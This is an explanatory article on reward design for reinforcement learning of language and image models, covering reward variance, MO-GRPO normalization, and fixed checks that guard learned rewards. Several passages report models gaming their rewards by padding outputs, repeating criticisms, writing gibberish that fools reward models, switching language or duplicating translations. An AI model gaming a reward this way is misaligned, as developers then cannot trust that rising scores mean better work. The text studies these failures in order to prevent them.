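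Razin and colleagues tested the effect with an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from the reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They moved the ground-truth reward's scores closer together without changing their order, which cut the variance from 0.26 to 0.11. Training on this reward, which was still perfectly accurate, improved Pythia much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models with variances of 0.31 to 0.63. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of those models worked better than the original ground-truth reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse.

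After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the true improvement, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. The comparison covers only six rewards, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that accuracy alone is a poor guide.

The variance also depends on the model being trained. Qwen2-7B learned the film quotation from an exact-match reward, but every answer from Qwen3-8B scored zero. A developer should therefore sample groups from the model they intend to train and count those whose scores are tied or differ by no more than a harmless rewording would change them.

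### Making cheating unprofitable

The reward curve can't show whether a model is exploiting errors in the reward function. Suppose a pass-or-fail check at first accepts 50% of answers, of which a tenth are wrong. Later it accepts 80%, of which half are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, while the share of answers that are both accepted and correct has fallen from 45% to 40%. Moya and colleagues proved that no analysis of the prompts, outputs and pass-or-fail results alone can detect this, because the same data could occur if every accepted answer were right. Someone has to check a sample of accepted answers by another method. In their experiments with small models and a language model, using such checks to correct the training reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

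Rewarding only recall, the share of the wanted material that an output contains, encourages a model to pad its output. Suppose a human reviewer makes four points about an essay. A model that makes four points, three of which match the reviewer's, has a recall of 0.75. If it makes 40 points and covers all four of the reviewer's, its recall rises to 1, but its precision, the share of its points that match, falls from 0.75 to 0.1. F1, which combines recall and precision, falls from 0.75 to 0.18.

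In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to criticize pairs of answers as human reviewers had. With recall as the reward, the models wrote far too many criticisms, and their benchmark results got worse as the reward rose. F1 worked better, but in long runs the models learned to repeat the same criticism. A language model matched the criticisms to the human ones, so the reward wasn't hard-coded, but a fixed rule based on recall also encourages models to write too much. For example, Jiang and colleagues' keyword reward led their model to write extremely long answers.

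Rangapur and colleagues looked for such incentives before training. They tried each of the 34 terms in OCRia-1's reward on answers they had constructed, and the results led them to three rules:

- **A term with nothing to compare gives zero.** When such terms gave a fixed middle score instead, an empty answer earned a quarter of the total.
- **A check on order requires content.** An empty page has nothing in the wrong order and would otherwise score well.
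- **A check on counts or labels requires correct placement.** Otherwise a page with every element in the wrong place could score well.

Penalizing one error can also encourage a worse one. If the reward penalizes only tables that break off before their closing tag, a model loses less reward by leaving out the whole table than by writing most of it. Rangapur and colleagues therefore apply the same penalty when a table has far fewer rows than in the reference. Their formatting tests check whether the expected bold and italic text is present but not whether other text is plain, so a model could increase its reward by putting everything in bold. To prevent this, the researchers apply a separate penalty when an output has more formatting than the page.

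For a page of 3,000 characters, OCRia-1's length filter and length penalty give these values, before the filter's further reduction for repetition and before weighting:

| Length of output | Factor on content scores | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 350 characters or fewer | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 12,700 | 0 | 1.00 |

An empty page still gets nothing, because the factor multiplies content scores that are already zero.

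### Balancing several rewards

A reward with many terms can fail even if each term is sound. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO gives the most weight to whichever reward varies most. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together, which makes both correlations 0.71.

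Ichihara and colleagues tested this by training 3-billion-parameter models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was a Japanese readability score and the other was BLEURT, a learned metric, so the experiment didn't test fixed rewards alone. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained Llama-3.2-3B's translations to those of the starting model.

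| Training | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Under GRPO, the model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, it restated the English sentence and received a readability score of 0.99. The damage was less severe for the other two models, which GPT-4o-mini still preferred to their starting versions after GRPO. MO-GRPO did best for all three. For Qwen2.5-3B, GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained version 88.8% of the time even though neither reward had changed by more than 0.01, so the preference evidently reflected something that neither reward measured.

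MO-GRPO normalizes each reward term separately, which caused problems in OCRia-1 because several of its terms are penalties that are usually zero. Suppose one of 12 transcriptions gets a penalty of 0.01 and the others get none. After normalization, that transcription's penalty term is −3.3, and it would also be −3.3 if the penalty were 1. A transcription can therefore lose more for a small fault than it gains for being the best one of the page. This is why the model stopped writing formatting marks in the run with this normalization, and its formatting and overall scores both fell.

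Rangapur and colleagues returned to weights set by hand. As a safeguard, they reduce the weight of a group of terms by up to 70% when outputs stop differing in their scores on those terms, unless the model is stuck and not yet good at the task. They also designed a version of the normalization that leaves out the penalties, but have tested it only on stored outputs, not in training.

### Fixed and learned rewards under heavier optimization

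An early comparison favored learned rewards. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI sampled several summaries of a post, used either ROUGE or a reward model to choose one, and had people judge the choices. As the number of samples grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a lower quality, than those chosen by the reward models. But when the researchers trained a policy hard enough against a reward model, people liked the policy's summaries less even as the predicted reward kept rising.

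Six years later, leading reward models still have this weakness. They give random text low scores, but *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed that optimization can produce gibberish that these models score above GPT-5's answers.

A reference-based score has an advantage here because the developer knows what the best possible output looks like. Only the reference itself gets full marks on edit distance, and gibberish can't come close to the maximum BLEU score when the reference is ordinary prose. A model may still earn partial credit in unwanted ways, as the summarizer trained on ROUGE-L did with its broken sentences. Reference-free formulas lack this protection. If the reward is a large JPEG file size, for example, noise scores highest.

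Fixed checks can also protect a learned reward. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaMAX3-8B to translate between many languages without reference translations. The main reward was MetricX, a learned metric that agrees closely with human ratings. The last two columns show spBLEU for translation out of and into a set of widely spoken languages.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | Out of | Into |
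|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 13.7 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 20.9 |

When MetricX was the only reward, the model nearly always wrote in the wrong language, because the metric doesn't check which language the prompt requested. A much smaller model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can also work with a reference translation, and it apparently treated the second copy as the reference.

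The language check gives −25, the lowest MetricX score, to any output in the wrong language. The alignment score pairs source words with output words of similar meaning and combines precision and recall in an F1, which counts for up to 20 points. If a ten-word translation of a ten-word sentence has nine matching pairs, its F1 is 0.9 and it gets 18 points. Adding ten invented words lowers the precision to 0.45, the F1 to 0.6 and the points to 12. Both checks use frozen networks that were not trained on human ratings of translations.

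For Azerbaijani-to-Portuguese translation, human raters preferred the final model in 42% of comparisons and the starting model in 24%. For English to Kannada, they preferred the final model in 51% and the starting model in 10%. Adding the fixed checks therefore allowed a learned reward that had ruined the model to improve it, but the checks didn't replace that reward.

### Choosing a reward for three tasks

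**Transcribing an invoice.** An invoice has one correct total, one date and one number, so a fixed reward is suitable. Edit distance over the whole page is not enough, because it counts a wrong total as a couple of characters. A better reward would combine three scores, with these weights:

- 0.6 for the share of key fields that match the reference exactly
- 0.3 for the share of table cells with the right value under the right heading
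- 0.1 for edit similarity over the whole page

Suppose the page has 1,200 characters and six key fields.

| Error | Loss under edit distance | Loss under combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 1,250 read as 1,520 | 0.0017 | 0.1002 |
| 30 characters of different spacing | 0.0250 | 0.0025 |

Edit distance alone penalizes the spacing 15 times as much as the wrong total, whereas the combined reward penalizes the wrong total 40 times as much as the spacing.

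No reward model is necessary here, but this reward should be tested on constructed answers, including an empty page, a page with the right numbers in the wrong cells, and one that lists every number as a possible total. The reward should accept only one value per field so that the last of these fails. It should not give credit when the items add up to the total, because the model could then raise its reward by changing a misread price to fit. Checking the sum is more useful for finding references that need another look. The model learns nothing from groups in which every transcription is perfect, so the training set needs difficult scans.

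A fixed reward isn't enough on its own to train a model to translate novels. A novel has many good translations, and BLEU or edit distance would train the model to copy the wording of whichever published one is used as the reference. The main score should come from a reward model or language model that has proved accurate at judging literary passages translated by the policy being trained. Fixed checks can then reject output in the wrong language and detect omissions.

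The developer might multiply the judge's score by a coverage factor, which is 1 when the word-alignment score is at least 0.7 and falls in proportion below that. A complete translation with a judge's score of 0.70 and an alignment score of 0.85 would get a reward of 0.70. A smoother version that leaves out a paragraph might get 0.78 from the judge but only 0.49 for alignment, so its reward would be 0.78 × 0.49/0.7, or 0.55. The threshold leaves room for free translation, whereas a reward that always rises with alignment might favor literal wording.

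BLEU is still useful outside the reward. Liu and colleagues used spBLEU to choose the weight of their alignment score, partly because training on learned metrics can inflate the scores of other learned metrics. A sudden fall in BLEU against the published translation would be a reason to stop and read the output. People should also compare whole chapters, since a sentence-level score won't show that a character's voice has changed.

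Suppose the prompt is "a watercolor poster of three foxes under the words Night Market". Edit distance can score the lettering after a text reader has extracted it. An object detector can count the foxes, but the reward must require exactly three separate animals so that extra foxes earn no reward. Neither NIQE nor FID measures whether the picture suits the prompt, and NIQE may penalize the watercolor style for differing from photographs. Composition and style therefore need a reward model trained on human preferences.

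The scores also need balancing. Suppose four pictures get 1.00, 1.00, 0.92 and 0.50 for lettering and 0.26, 0.27, 0.28 and 0.27 for human preference. The standard deviations are about 0.21 and 0.007, so if the developer adds the scores, the total depends almost entirely on lettering until the text in the pictures is spelled equally well. That may be acceptable for a poster, but the preference score should count for more in a street scene with one small sign. Normalizing each score separately would give preference more influence, and is safer here than in OCRia-1 because neither score is a penalty that is usually zero. A second text reader and a second detector, both kept out of training, can check the lettering and the foxes, but people should judge whether the pictures have become better illustrations.
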